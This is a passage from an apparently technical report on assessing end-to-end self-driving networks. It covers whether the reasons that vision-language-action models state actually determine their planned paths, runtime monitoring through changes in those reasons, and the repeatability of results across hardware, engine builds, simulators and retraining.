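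Some models that name reasons for their decisions do not base the decisions on those reasons, so they are not concept bottlenecks. The model by Hosseini Azad and colleagues chooses among four actions and 21 reasons, but it computes the action first and passes the action probabilities to the part that selects the reasons. Changing "obstacle: person" by hand therefore could not change the decision to stop. Their list of 33 acceptable action-reason pairs also allows "solid line on the left" as a reason both for stopping and for moving forward, so a pair can count as correct even if it explains very little.

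### Detected objects as evidence

Most large planners output objects, lanes or predicted movements that people can read, but the plan can also draw on other internal information. A pedestrian shown on the display may therefore not have influenced the planned path. The readable outputs are a design choice, and *GGDriver* (2026) presents a planner that needs no perception labels. In PARA-Drive, which runs tasks like UniAD's in parallel, the planner operates independently of the auxiliary tasks, according to *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026).

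The blank-camera test on VAD-Base showed that the gap between what a planner detects and what it plans can be large. For the dusk recording, an engineer could delete the pedestrian from the object list, if the design allows it, and separately from the image. If only the image edit changes the braking, the planner did not use the displayed object.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, argues for keeping such outputs anyway. The parts of its network exchange learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers without fixed meanings, but the network also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout (*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, 2025). Waymo wants these outputs for checking safety while the car drives, for simulation and for evaluating the results. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer in the car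 that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can act as a "hard backstop".

If the object list contains a pedestrian and the proposed path runs through the pedestrian's position, a checker can reject the path, whatever the planner's reasons for choosing it. The list then supports a claim about the vehicle's safety, which the assessor can test by supplying bad paths and counting how many the checker accepts. The list is less useful for explaining why the planner chose a path. A diagram in Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows both objects and embeddings alongside the decoder that outputs driving actions, so the driving may depend on information that isn't in the list.

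The checker also depends on what the car has detected. If the system misses the pedestrian for a second, the list may omit her and the checker may accept a path that brakes too late. Waymo calls the layer independent, but its 2025 post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the same decoder that generates the paths. An assessor would need to know how often the two fail together, but neither post gives figures. Waymo is also arguing against its competitors. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that their growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks.

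### A policy graph fitted to behaviour

An assessor without access to the network can fit a simpler model to the car's recorded behaviour and study that instead. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, using 830 nuScenes recordings, each about 20 seconds long with two frames a second.

Each node of their graph is a state described by 11 features, including speed class, position in the lane, and whether there is a crosswalk, traffic light or pedestrian ahead. Each edge is an action, such as "brake" or "go straight", with the probability that it leads to a given next state. The researchers then listed "desires", each defined by a set of states and the actions that fulfil the desire in those states. For example, letting a pedestrian cross means braking or stopping when both a crosswalk and a pedestrian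 are ahead.

The intention value of a desire in a state is the total probability of all paths through the graph that end with the desire fulfilled. Suppose a pedestrian is at a crosswalk and the car brakes immediately 60% of the time. Another 30% of the time, it continues to a state where it brakes half the time. In the remaining cases, it drives past. The intention value is then 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75. Montese and colleagues attribute an intention to the car when the value is above a threshold that they set at 0.5.

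They measure interpretability by how often the car was in a state with at least one attributed intention, which was 75.7% of the time. They measure reliability by the probability that an attributed intention would be fulfilled, which was 92.0%. The intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk arose only 1.0% of the time and had an 83.6% probability of fulfilment.

The reliability score is less reassuring than it sounds, because it covers only states where the fulfilment probability exceeds 0.5 and so can't fall below 50%. The researchers also calculated it from the graph itself, so it measures how predictable the graph's behaviour is, not how well the graph predicts new driving. nuScenes records human driving, so the study tests the method but doesn't examine a driving network.

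Such a graph can still help an assessor find recordings worth watching. It assigned an intention to ignore a stop sign 3.2% of the time, and an assessor can check those scenes. At night, the graph contained no intention to approach or ignore a stop sign. Montese and colleagues suggest this could be due to poor vision, wrong labels or a lack of night recordings near stop signs. The last is the most likely, because a moving car near a stop sign either brakes or doesn't, so such recordings would have shown one of the two intentions. In another scene, a late intention to change lanes led the researchers to discover that a lane divider was missing from the map.

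The graph would probably not show the late stop. It has no feature for brake lights or for the distance to the pedestrian, and an intention counts as fulfilled whether the car brakes at once or two frames later. A high overall match with the driving would not show that a simplified model is right about pedestrians at crosswalks. If they account for 1% of the moments, the model could be wrong about every one of those moments and still agree with the policy 99% of the time.

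In one nuScenes scene with such a mismatch, another vehicle cut in without signalling, and the car braked to avoid it. According to the graph, the best action was to accelerate and turn right to complete a lane change. The graph could explain the braking only as having a 20% chance of raising the intention to change lanes to the left by 0.008, because the list of desires did not include avoiding a collision.

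## Experiments on the reasons a driving model states in words

Anyone can read a sentence such as "Slowing for a pedestrian entering the road", which, unlike a heat map, names a cause. Researchers have generated such sentences for driving networks since at least 2018, when Jinkyu Kim and colleagues published *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* and its dataset BDD-X, in which people describe what a driver did and why. The researchers trained a separate network on these descriptions, so its sentences commented on the driving but played no part in the decisions.

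A VLA such as *Alpamayo-R1* itself writes the text before it produces the path. Other designs produce text and action side by side. Patapati and colleagues built a planner that computes steering and speed from one internal output and starts its written reason from another. They argue that producing both in the same pass "eliminates potential mismatches". But two outputs of one pass can disagree, and the training objective they give has terms for steering, speed, smoothness and collisions but none for the text.

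### How a network learns to give reasons

During training, *Alpamayo-R1* learns to predict the reasons that label each recording, much as it learns to predict the driver's path. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the result as

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

where o is what the car observes, z the text and a the path. The last factor contains o as well as z, which is why the path can follow the images and ignore the text. Imitation training doesn't penalise this as long as both outputs resemble the recorded ones.

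The labels can also be wrong about the human driver's reasons. NVIDIA criticises earlier datasets because the labelling used the whole clip, including events the driver could not yet have seen, and because many of the reasons were vague, such as "sunny weather". Its own labels link each decision to evidence visible beforehand, but they are still an onlooker's interpretation.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes taking the labels from a rule-based planner instead. The planner records which constraints applied, which paths it considered and which one it chose, and software turns this record into text. These labels correctly describe the planner's decisions. But a VLA trained to imitate the planner could still learn to produce the text and the path separately, so the paper's conclusion that the reasoning is tied to the action "by construction" is true only of the planner.

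Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves driving. NVIDIA reports that *Alpamayo-R1* planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths, which suggests that its reasoning is functional. The reasoning could still be unfaithful if learning to write about pedestrians improved the network's internal features and the network planned the path directly from those features.

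Their strictest definition of faithfulness requires the images to affect the path only through the text. A driving network could hardly meet it, because "yield to the pedestrian" doesn't specify the road's curvature. An assessor can accept a weaker requirement, that the text determines the decision (whether to brake, and for whom) while the images supply the geometry.

### Editing the text

Researchers can test whether the text determines the decision by keeping the images fixed, changing the text and letting the model plan again. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues did this with four VLAs in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They deleted each model's own text, replaced it with meaningless punctuation of the same length, or changed the decision it stated, for example from "nudge left" around a stopped truck to "nudge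 right".

A model might react to any unfamiliar wording, so they also tried a paraphrase and subtracted its effect. The table shows how many metres further the path moved, averaged over its points, than it did after the paraphrase. For scale, the last column shows the effect of blanking the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Punctuation only | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blank |
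|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

Replacing the text with punctuation changed AutoVLA's path more than making the text state a different decision. AutoVLA evidently depends on having some text there, but much less on what the text means. ORION's weak response is unsurprising, since its planner uses an internal summary instead of the written words.

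Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its text had almost no effect, but all three changes of meaning moved the path by about half a metre or more. According to Manalu and colleagues, the only difference between this model and the Alpamayo-R1 weights they tested is that it went through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the link between text and path, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

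Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link is weak, because even the largest effect for Alpamayo-1.5 was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. This is a strict comparison, since a model without cameras can't see the road. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which could determine whether a car stops before a crosswalk or on it. But the distances don't show whether the path moved in the direction that the new sentence called for.

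The edited sentences also contradict the images. If someone replaced the sentence about the pedestrian with "the path ahead is clear" and the car then drove at her, its reasoning would be faithful but its driving would be dangerous. A car that responds only weakly to false text may be safer, even though its text is then a poor explanation of its driving.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons, and its path did not change. They tested a single scene, whereas Manalu and colleagues averaged over 349 driving events. Both results can be right, because an average shift of 0.6 metres may combine large shifts in some scenes with none in others. An assessor who wants to know about the late stop therefore has to run the test on the recording of that stop.

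The main part of *CausalDriveBench* compares 13 models on 7,285 questions about which objects in a scene affect the car. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, less than the 45.8% expected from guessing, although answers that the software could not parse counted as wrong. Across the models, the share of correct answers was almost unrelated to the error of the planned path (r = −0.1), but 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Answering these questions is also a different task from giving the reason for a path the model itself planned.

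### Comparing the stated action with the path

Checking whether the path carries out the stated action requires no editing. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved the consistency between reasoning and action in *Alpamayo-R1* by 37%. Because this is a relative gain, an assessor can't work out from it how often the two still disagree.

Manalu and colleagues checked whether each model's path matched its text in scenes where the text said the car would go left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM and 66 of 74 from PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance.

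The measure is coarse because it uses only the sideways position of the path's last point. On a bend to the right, a car can nudge left around a parked van and still end up to the right of where it was pointing. This may explain some of the Alpamayo models' mismatches, since their sentences often describe such nudges. The paths described as "left" should still end further left on the whole, but for Alpamayo-1.5 the two medians were one centimetre apart.

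AutoVLA had the best agreement between text and path, although changing the meaning of its text had little effect on the path. One possible reason is that AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, the text and the path can both follow it without either influencing the other.

Foutter and colleagues point out that agreement between a model's stated reasons and its actions is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They also check the steps before the action: whether the description fits the images, whether the justification fits the description, and whether the manoeuvre fits the justification. A model can pass all these checks and still compute its path in a way that its stated reasoning does not describe. They trained a critic to detect inconsistencies and used it to reward a planner during reinforcement learning. By their measure, faithfulness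 was 4% higher than with the existing method of rewarding agreement and 18% higher than with training on path error alone.

For 200 samples, an annotator also compared text from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The path often improved even when the text stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is not evidence that the stated reasons have become more accurate.

### Removing or degrading the images

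If a model writes the same description with and without the image, the description can't have come from the image. *DriveBench*, by Xie and colleagues (2025), uses this idea to test vision-language models with clean, corrupted and absent images. According to Manalu and colleagues' summary, Song and colleagues (2025) trained driving models with and without images, written reasoning and other information supplied as text. Planning could remain good without the images or the reasoning, but it got worse without the other text. Some of the planners tested on nuScenes likewise depended very little on camera input.

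Removing a single object is a more precise test. In 425 cases across three VLAs, Manalu and colleagues erased from the images the object that a model had named as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections. The text the models then wrote never treated the erased object as still present, which is good evidence that what these models write about objects depends on the images. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text.

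In real driving, poor camera images are more common than edited ones. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran *Alpamayo-R1* on 1,996 recorded clips, first clean and then with eight degradations: four levels of noise, two levels of fog, darkness, and excessive brightness. They reset the random seed before each run so that differences in random sampling did not affect the comparison. They counted any difference in wording as a change in the text.

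The text changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 degraded cases. The path moved by 21.8 metres on average in those cases and by 4.1 metres in the others. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts of all 64 points on the path, so it is 8d metres if every point moves by d metres. The averages therefore correspond to about 2.7 metres per point when the text changed and half a metre when it didn't.

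The association is strong, but Priyadershi and Frtunikj say it may not be causal. Degraded images can change the text and the path independently. When they stopped the model from writing its reason, the path's average error relative to the human driver's path rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres, which is some evidence that the text influences the path. However, Manalu and colleagues found that replacing Alpamayo-R1's text with punctuation moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did. Some of the benefit may come from having text where the path generator normally receives it, whatever the text means.

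### A changed reason as a warning

If fog tends to disturb the text and the path together, a monitor can use a change in the text as an alarm, even if the path generator never uses the text. To test this, Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted a path as unsafe if it moved by more than 5 metres on their combined measure, or roughly 0.6 metres per point.

| Degradation | Text changed | Path moved beyond threshold | Share of these shifts caught | False alarms among other cases |
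|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest noise | 18.1% | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Darkness | 39.0% | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Strongest noise | 52.7% | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% |
| All eight conditions | 34.1% | 43.8% | 64.7% | 10.2% |

The alarm works best when the degradation is mild. It detects paths that have moved, and calling them "unsafe" is too strong because a path can move without getting worse. In darkness, more than half the paths moved beyond the threshold, but the average error relative to the human driver's path rose by only 5 centimetres.

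Unchanged text is much weaker evidence that the path has stayed the same than changed text is that it has moved. In the paper's results, the path moved beyond the threshold in nearly a quarter of the cases where the text stayed the same, and in more than half of such cases under the strongest noise. The model's text sounded equally confident whether the image was clean or corrupted. In one case, the text no longer mentioned the vehicle directly ahead and stated that nothing needed attention.

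The experiment compares each degraded image with a clean copy, which a car on the road doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the text from one moment to the next, or training a small network to predict large shifts from the text, but have tested neither. A monitor that compares successive sentences would also have to distinguish a failing camera from a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, since both can change the text abruptly. NVIDIA's rubric rates the form of each method's output. Reasoning traces score the same as causal methods for runtime monitoring but much lower for investigating incidents.

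### Reading the trace of the late stop

Suppose the log shows "Keep lane since the road ahead is clear" for a second after the pedestrian steps out, and then "Slow down for the pedestrian". The second sentence suggests that information about her had reached the part of the network that generates the text. Its delay is a good reason to examine perception first. The first sentence is weaker evidence that the network had not detected her, because the network can use different information to produce the text and the path.

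Neither sentence establishes why the car braked. To find out, an engineer still needs to run the model on the edited scenes, one with only the pedestrian and one with only the brake lights, and should have it plan a new path and write a new reason for each.

This check on the images must accompany any trace that an assessor uses as evidence of a cause. A separate test, which edits the sentence but keeps the images and uses a paraphrase for comparison, shows whether the text influenced the path. If the braking depends on the pedestrian but not on the sentence, the sentence named a real cause but did not help produce the braking. That may be enough for a crash investigator, but it doesn't support a developer's claim that the car is safe because it reasons before it acts.

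### Using stated facts to reject paths

Developers can also connect text and path with an explicit rule outside the network. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) left an existing planner unchanged and had a separate vision-language model fill in a fact sheet for each scene. The sheet includes the traffic light, the vehicle ahead, other road users and the free distance to the next required stop. A fixed rule then removes any candidate path that contradicts the sheet, such as one that crosses the stop line at a red light. If the rule removes every candidate, the system keeps the planner's original choice.

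When the rule changes the path, an assessor can look up which fact caused the change and compare it with the scene. On a benchmark of difficult scenes, the planner's score rose from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100. To test whether the facts helped, the researchers also changed the path in the same frames without using facts. The fact sheet scored 2.0 points higher than this control, but the 95% interval was −0.1 to 4.2, which includes zero. With exact facts taken from maps and annotations, the advantage was 3.6 points and the interval excluded zero.

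Jain and colleagues also gave the facts to a learned component that ranks the paths. When they withheld the facts, the component chose a different path in more than a third of the frames. It scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them, a difference within the margin of error. Text can therefore affect a network's decisions without improving them, and nobody could tell which fact had changed a decision in this component.

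The explicit rule makes each change traceable, but the stated fact behind it may be false. The rule changed the path in 1,221 frames, and the simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40% of them. Omissions are harder to notice, because a fact missing from the sheet does not appear in the record of changes. On real images, the vision-language model missed about a third of the red lights and described the way as clear in a fifth of the scenes where the car had to stop. If it had left the pedestrian at dusk off the sheet for a second, the rule would have had no basis for rejecting a path that braked too late for her.

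## Experiments on repeating a decision after retraining or on other hardware

An engineer can edit the pedestrian out of the dusk recording, run the same network on both versions, and compare when the car brakes. If the car brakes at a different moment each time she replays the unedited recording, she can't attribute a difference of a tenth of a second between the versions to the pedestrian.

"Repeating the decision" can mean four different things, and success at one doesn't imply success at the others:

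- running the same software on the same chip with the same recorded input;
- compiling the same trained network again, or running it on another chip;
- playing the same scenario again in a simulator, where the network's output affects what it sees next;
- training a new network with the same recipe on the same data.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Neural networks mostly compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps about seven. Near 100,000,000 it can represent only every eighth whole number, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000. The order of the operations then decides the result:

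(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A layer of a driving network may add up thousands of products for each number it outputs. A graphics processor (GPU) splits such a sum among many small processing units and then adds the partial sums. The programs that do this, called kernels, split the sum differently, so two correct kernels can give results that differ in the last digits.

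Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that a rounding error is the same every time if the program, hardware, settings and order of operations stay the same. Results vary when something changes that order, such as a different compiler setting or parallel threads that finish in a different sequence.

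A difference in the seventh digit matters most when a network scores two options almost equally. Suppose a planner picks the highest-scoring path, and "brake now" scores 0.50001 while "carry on" scores 0.50000. A rounding difference of 0.00002 can reverse the choice and change the planned path by metres.

A network that outputs braking force directly has no such switch, so at first its braking differs only imperceptibly between runs. But on the road, each output changes the next camera image, so the difference can grow. If the car arrives at a junction a moment later, another driver may pull out in front of it instead of waiting, and the two runs then differ greatly. Feedback can also remove a difference, as when a car that has drifted a millimetre to the left steers back.

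### The same software on the same input

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) tested language models on various NVIDIA GPUs and found that repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit if the GPU model, software versions, number format, kernels and division of work between GPUs stayed the same. The main exception is atomic operations, in which parallel threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish. These have become rare in current software for running language models, according to the paper. The tests covered ordinary language-model software, not a vision-language-action (VLA) model in a car, so a developer still has to check the rest of the driving system.

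According to *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), the neural-network processor in Apple's M1 chip returned the same output, byte for byte, over 200 repeats, in a fresh process and after an independent recompilation. Changing the number of inputs it processed together did not change the output either.

On GPUs, the result often depends on how many inputs are processed together. *DiFR* (2025) explains that on a language-model server, the order of additions can depend on how many requests the server is handling. A car handles only its own input, but an engineer who replays thousands of recordings in a data centre will probably process them in batches, so her results may differ slightly from the car's, even on the same model of GPU.

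### A rebuilt network or another chip

Developers usually convert a trained network before they put it in a car. NVIDIA's TensorRT, for example, turns it into an "engine", a program optimised for a particular chip. It merges layers, often stores the weights in 16 or 8 bits instead of 32, and times the candidate kernels for each operation to pick the fastest. When two kernels are almost equally fast, a small fluctuation in timing during the build can change which one it picks.

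Shafi, Rai and colleagues, in *Demystifying TensorRT*, measured how this affects a network's outputs. For each of several image classifiers, they built three engines on each of two small NVIDIA boards, the Jetson Xavier NX and AGX. All the engines for a classifier came from the same trained weights and received the same 60,000 images. The table shows how many images got different labels from two engines.

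| Classifier | Two builds on the AGX board | One build on each board |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 183 to 243 | 359 to 380 |
| VGG-16 | 0 to 269 | 438 to 451 |
| Inception-v4 | 296 to 497 | 288 to 485 |

The largest of these figures is about 0.8% of the images. For Inception-v4, rebuilding the engine on the same board changed about as many labels as moving to the other board. A developer's assurance that the chip hasn't changed is therefore enough only if the engine hasn't changed either.

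The rate would probably be lower on clear images. The researchers added artificial noise, and at the stronger of the two levels the classifiers were wrong on 86% to 90% of the images. A classifier that is close to guessing has many near-ties. In *Repercussions of Using DNN Compilers on Edge GPUs*, Shafi, Pandit and colleagues found that when two ResNet-18 engines disagreed, their probabilities differed by only 0.001 to 0.007.

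Rebuilding a network also changed how long it took to process an image. Three builds of VGG-16 on the AGX board averaged 113, 130 and 125 milliseconds per image, measured with a profiling tool that slowed them down. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 22 centimetres in the difference between the fastest and slowest averages, so the car could act on the same decision at different points on the road depending on the build.

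Reduced precision can't be the only cause of these disagreements, because pairs of engines built with full 32-bit numbers disagreed on up to 347 images. Developers still have good reasons to reduce precision. Going from 32 to 8 bits cut ResNet-50's time per image from 8.8 to 2.3 milliseconds, and accuracy fell by about 2% at most across the networks tested.

Average accuracy is a poor check on whether the network in the car still behaves like the one the developer trained. ResNet-18 scored 71.96% both before conversion and as a 16-bit TensorRT engine, yet 16-bit engines of the same network gave different labels for hundreds of images. *Energy-efficient operation of neural operators for virtual sensing* (2026) notes that an engine can repeat its own output perfectly without agreeing with the original model. For a driving policy, the developer should compare the planned paths before and after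 conversion scene by scene, because they can't tell from results on classifiers how far a path would move.

Results also differ between the large GPUs on which developers run many of their tests. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) ran seven matrix multiplications, the main operation in a neural network, on NVIDIA's A100, L40S and H100. With kernels from NVIDIA's standard library, none of the seven gave identical results on all three GPUs. Where results differed between two GPUs, 88% to 99% of the output numbers were different, though by no more than five millionths of the output's scale. These differences are far below the rounding error of the 16-bit format that many models use, so a language model would usually still write the same text. With kernels that add in a fixed order, all seven multiplications gave identical results on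 the three GPUs.

### The same scenario in a simulator

Many driving simulators run on game engines, whose makers prioritize smooth graphics over repeatable results. A game engine may calculate physics, images and the movements of other road users in parallel, and the order of these calculations can change from run to run.

Chance and colleagues measured the effect in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. Vehicles and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints at a T-junction, with no driving network involved. The researchers ran each of six tests 1,000 times and recorded how much each road user's position at a given moment varied between runs. The table shows this spread (the standard deviation) where it was largest.

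| Test | All runs | Computer load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | practically 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The researchers had set 1 centimetre as the largest acceptable spread. CARLA stayed within that limit only when they kept the computer's load at or below 75% and ended each run at the first collision. A simulation can therefore be precise enough to show whether the car hits the pedestrian, but not where the car ends up afterwards.

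Rare deviations are easy to miss when a test is repeated only a few times. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and the other three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. If the true rate is 0.3%, there is a 74% chance of seeing no deviation in 100 runs.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, also tested the driving systems, using five combinations of driving software with CARLA or another simulator, BeamNG. They called a test "hard flaky" if it passed in some reruns and failed in others, which happened in 1% to 74% of tests, depending on the combination and the safety requirement. In one pair of reruns, the car avoided a cyclist the first time and hit him the second. When they kept the worst result from several reruns instead of running each test once, they found between 12 and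 888 more failures.

The end-to-end system, Transfuser, produced considerably more flaky tests than the modular one, Pylot. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this result doesn't establish that end-to-end networks are inherently less repeatable. In more recent tests, the variation nearly always began in the simulator.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran those tests with TransFuser++, a later version of the same system. They ran each of the 220 scenarios in Bench2Drive, a current closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, ten times and counted violations such as collisions and running red lights. The counts differed between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%), and 46 of these produced three or more different results.

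To find where the runs began to differ, the researchers compared recordings of everything the policy observed and did. The runs differed in all 220 scenarios, and in 217 the difference appeared within the first three observations, about a tenth of a second after the start. This suggests that the cause is the way CARLA sets up a scenario. The researchers also report that the similarity between two runs fell below 10% after 12 seconds, but this figure exaggerates the difference. Their measure multiplies the similarities of all observations and actions, 480 of them after 12 seconds, so an average similarity of 99.5% is enough to bring the product below 10%.

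The other 124 scenarios ended with the same violations every time, although no two runs were identical. The small differences between runs either disappeared or didn't affect the result. Where they did affect it, other vehicles were usually the reason. In one run of one scenario, a car cut in ahead of the policy's car and caused a severe crash. In another run, it stayed slightly further back, and the policy's car could continue after a milder collision. The number of collisions with vehicles varied much more than the number with pedestrians.

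Simulators differ greatly in this respect. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with its own driving agent, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky.

Researchers often discard flaky tests, whose results vary between identical runs. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) removed the 1% to 5% of its test cases that were flaky. This cleans the dataset but makes the safety assessment worse, because a scenario that sometimes ends in a crash is likely to be one in which the car has little margin. If a simulated version of the late stop ends with the car touching the pedestrian in three of ten runs, the assessor should record three in ten and ask for more runs, since that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

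*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes another approach, which is to run the scenario in two simulators and trust the results more when they agree. Agreement is less reassuring if both simulators have the same flaw, such as unrealistic light at dusk.

Once a simulator has revealed a failure, an engineer can also reproduce it without the simulator. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the messages that passed between the modules of a driving system during simulated tests and fed them to the planning module alone. The planner reproduced the same 658 collision failures every time, and reproducing a failure took 44% to 78% less time. The method needs a separate planning module whose inputs can be recorded. For an end-to-end system, the nearest equivalent is an open-loop replay of the camera images.

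### The same recipe trained again

Retraining can change results by far more than the last digits. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained a driving network 12 times, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The network received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, and learned from 10 hours of simulated driving. A test drive in CARLA counted as a success if the car reached its destination in time without a collision.

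| Traffic | Variation in success rate, random starting weights | Image-processing part pretrained on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Empty town | 23% | 4% |
| Regular traffic | 26% | 12% |
| Dense traffic | 42% | 38% |

The paper calls these figures variances but treats them as the amount by which the success rate can change, so they are best read as a rough indication of the size of that change. Variation between repeated tests in CARLA is unlikely to explain them. When the researchers tested their network three times in each condition, the standard deviation of its success rate was usually about 2 percentage points and never more than 8.

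Pretraining gave all the networks the same starting weights for image processing. This removed most of the variation in the empty town but very little in dense traffic, where the car has to react to other road users.

Two of the pretrained networks drove differently, although the recordings, network design and training settings were the same. One often drove into other vehicles, especially from behind, and seemed to have learned a less general braking policy. The other crashed less and completed more drives, but it tended to stop even when there was no threat and ran out of time more often. An assessor who had approved the second network would have had no reason to expect that the same data, design and settings could also produce the first.

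This is an example of underspecification, which means that the training data and the tests don't determine which of many possible networks the developer gets. Suppose pedestrians and brake lights always occur together in the recordings. A network that brakes for either (policy A), one that brakes only for both (policy B) and one that ignores pedestrians will then all match the recordings perfectly. The random seed may determine which one training produces. Testing on held-out recordings can't distinguish these networks, just as it couldn't expose the reliance on the dashboard light.

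More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help either. Codevilla and colleagues also trained networks on 2, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and in most conditions the 10-hour networks did best. With more data, more drives failed because the car stopped and never set off again. Stationary cars in the recordings mostly stay stationary, so the networks learned to associate low speed with not accelerating.

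These networks are small by current standards. Today's VLAs start from much larger pretrained models, which might make retraining more predictable, but the results in dense traffic are a reason to test whether it does. That test needs many runs, because if 43.6% of Bench2Drive's scenarios can change between reruns of a single network, one run of each of two networks can't separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the simulator.

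Developers also tend to train several networks and keep the best. In one comparison with other methods, Codevilla and colleagues reported the best of five seeds. This is a sensible way to choose a product, but the score describes only that network, not the training method. The score is probably also too high, because the test is noisy and part of the best network's lead comes from luck. An assessor should ask how many networks the developer trained, and whether the developer retested the chosen one on scenarios not used to choose it.

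An explanation of a network's behavior may not hold after retraining. If tests with edited scenes showed that the network brakes for a lone pedestrian, the engineer has to repeat them on the retrained network.

### Two versions with the same pass rate

Suppose an old and a new version of a driving policy each pass 99% of 10,000 scenarios, so each fails 100. The number of scenarios where their results differ can range from 0, if both fail the same 100, to 200, if the new version has fixed all 100 old failures and introduced 100 others. If the failures were unrelated, the two versions would share only about one failure, and their results would differ in about 198 scenarios.

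The same problem can occur when the score improves. A new version that passes 99.2% of scenarios has only 80 failures, but all 80 could be scenarios that the old version handled safely. If they all involve pedestrians at dusk, and the old failures were scraped kerbs in car parks, the new version is more dangerous.

The assessor should therefore ask how many scenarios only the old version passes and how many only the new version passes, with a list of each. If the simulator is flaky, she also needs to know how often the old version's result changes when a test is repeated. If two rounds of tests with the old version give different results on 150 scenarios, different results on 200 scenarios between the old and new versions don't reveal much about the update.

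### A thousand runs without a failure

Suppose a version completes 1,000 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% at p = 0.003. The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. In general, n runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n.

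Each condition in this calculation limits what she can conclude:

- The runs must be independent. A thousand replays of one recording on deterministic software amount to one run, because the second replay was certain to give the same result as the first.
- The bound applies to the mix of scenarios in the test. If only 10 of the 1,000 involved a pedestrian at dusk, the bound for such scenes is about 26%.
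- It applies to the version tested. After retraining, the count starts again, unless the developer can give evidence that the change doesn't affect these scenarios.

The bound is also far too loose for rare accidents. In Fraunhofer's *Explainable Statistical Evaluation of an Automated Driving System Functionality*, the safety company exida puts the fatality rate on German motorways at 1.41 per ten million hours of driving. By the same formula, a developer would need about 21 million hours of driving without a fatal accident to show that a system is no worse than this, and would have to repeat those hours for the next version.

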